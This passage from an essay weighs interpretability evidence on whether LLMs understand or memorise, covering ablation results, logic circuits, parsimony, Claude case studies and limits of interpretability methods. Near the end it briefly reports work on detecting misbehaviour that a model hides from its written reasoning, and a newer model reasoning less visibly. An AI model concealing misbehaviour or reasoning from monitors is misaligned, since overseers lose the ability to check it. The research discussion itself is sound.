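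| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that shared, reusable mechanisms exist alongside memorised material. They do not mention the arithmetic result, which fits their account less well. In one problem about sheep, the altered model wrote exactly the same reasoning as before, correctly reached 20, 80 and 160, and then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised components that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, a component with a sound method can have a low average because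 it is specialised. In that case, the study can show how widely a component is used, but that alone can't distinguish understanding from memorisation.

According to Beckmann and Queloz, researchers have also found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but poorer mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. A model will readily accept that all apples are fruits if all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits. It is less likely to accept that some apples are institutions if all apples are vegetation and all vegetation is an institution, although Beckmann and Queloz count both arguments as valid. The examples are not perfectly matched, because the first concludes "all" and the second "some", and in modern logic the step to "some" also requires that apples exist. A better test would change only the nouns. People also tend to judge arguments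 by whether the conclusion is believable, which psychologists call belief bias, so the model shares this weakness with humans.

### Is parsimony a human standard?

Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture gives us less reason to trust LLMs. In their view, the aim of mature understanding is parsimony, which means explaining the most facts with the fewest principles. Someone who relies on a few sound principles will probably handle new cases well, while a model with the same test score may be using many shallow rules that fail in those cases.

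There is a reason to value parsimony that has nothing to do with human psychology. Suppose a system could have learned any one of *N* rules, and a tester gives it *m* random cases. The chance that some rule which is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time will pass every case is at most

*N*(1 − ε)^*m*

If the possible rules can be written in 20 binary digits, *N* is about a million, and around 1,840 cases bring the chance below 1% for rules that are wrong more than 1% of the time. If they take 1,000 digits, the tester needs around 69,000 cases. So a good record is stronger evidence when the system, whether a person, a Martian or a machine, had only simple rules available to it. The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble those in the test.

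This argument supports simple rules but does not require a single mechanism. If three independent methods are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 97.2% of the time. The network that adds modulo 113 works in a similar way, since its five circles correct one another. Beckmann and Queloz use that network both as their best example of a unifying principle and as a first glimpse of the mixture of mechanisms. The number of mechanisms matters less than whether their errors coincide and what happens when they disagree. The circuits for logic and plausibility are a bad combination because one tends to lead to wrong answers in just those cases where the other is needed.

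Some subjects also have few unifying principles. Knowing the past tenses of English verbs requires the rule for adding "-ed" and a long list of exceptions. Medicine has general principles, but also many facts that do not follow from them. A mind with a simpler account of these subjects would understand them less well. Parsimony is therefore a reasonable standard for any mind only if we don't demand more parsimony than the subject allows.

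Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts too, but argue that people can notice and override a shortcut and look for a simpler explanation. They illustrate this ambition with Einstein's description of the aim of science. But science is the work of many people who check one another over long periods, so comparing it with a single answer from an LLM repeats the mistake of measuring machines against humans at their best.

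LLMs also have some ability to check whether they can answer a question. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead it by default to say it cannot answer, and others for familiar names that switch this response off. Claude declines to answer when asked which sport "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, plays. The check can fail when Claude recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. For example, it credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper he did not write, apparently because it recognised his name. This check is much cruder than a careful person's, but the difference seems to be one of degree, and newer models may have better checks.

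When a model mixes sound reasoning with cruder rules of thumb, the mixture matters most to the people relying on it when it affects the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to enquire about. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The woman's symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the question had not mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested loss of appetite, which fitted another candidate diagnosis. In this textbook case, the model reached its answer through a sensible diagnosis. In other cases, the researchers found many rules of thumb working in parallel, some of them less medically sound, so a doctor would want to know which kind of process had produced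 the answer for a particular patient.

### How far the explanations can be trusted

A network may look more complicated than it is because researchers have described it badly. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a complicated mixture of all the available frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication reveals a simple method. The networks convert multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

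With the smaller modulus 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6, the network can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents to get 5 and finding the remainder for 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 leaves 5 when divided by 7. Anyone who had judged the network by the earlier analysis would have attributed to it a mess that came from the choice of tool. Some of the untidiness in LLMs could also come from the tools used to study them.

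Researchers can also find patterns where there are none. In 2009 a group put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, which can happen when researchers test many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If they test 10,000 voxels and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem to respond. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that common methods of interpreting networks, even some that involve interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random connections. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An untrained network is a useful control, as it is for brain scores.

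The case studies of Claude also give a selective picture. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they mostly present successes. The method does not explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. Some interventions worked only when they were far stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. The researchers also label features with familiar concepts, so they are probably more likely to recognise a mechanism that resembles human reasoning than one that does not. Unfamiliar mechanisms may therefore be more common in the three-quarters of prompts without a satisfying explanation.

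Small networks are easier to explain fully, but it is risky to generalise from them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained with different settings can learn quite different mechanisms for the same sum. The number of frequencies also depends on the network's design. Some simple designs use every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulus 113 instead of five. If two small networks can differ this much on one task, a circuit found in one LLM is weak evidence about how another works.

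Interpretability researchers disagree about how much further they can get. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field has been too pessimistic. Researchers once found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of an older vision network, but changes to the design have made 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata believes that most units in even the largest language models are now understandable. Knowing what each unit responds to is a big step, but it does not explain how the units combine to produce an answer, just as a list of features for 6, 9 and 5 would not explain how Claude adds.

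Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. Lindsey attributes the change to present-day safety needs, such as finding out why models misbehave. Anthropic's team now focuses on work that can improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text may reveal less about how it solves them.

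Researchers can answer some questions about understanding without a complete account of the network. To show that a model has a general method for addition, they need to explain only the circuit for addition and test it on enough sums. To show that the model will always use that method, they also have to rule out every memorised answer or shallow rule that could override it, and these could be anywhere in the network. Researchers can therefore use interpretability to show that a model has a competence more easily than to show that the model will use it.
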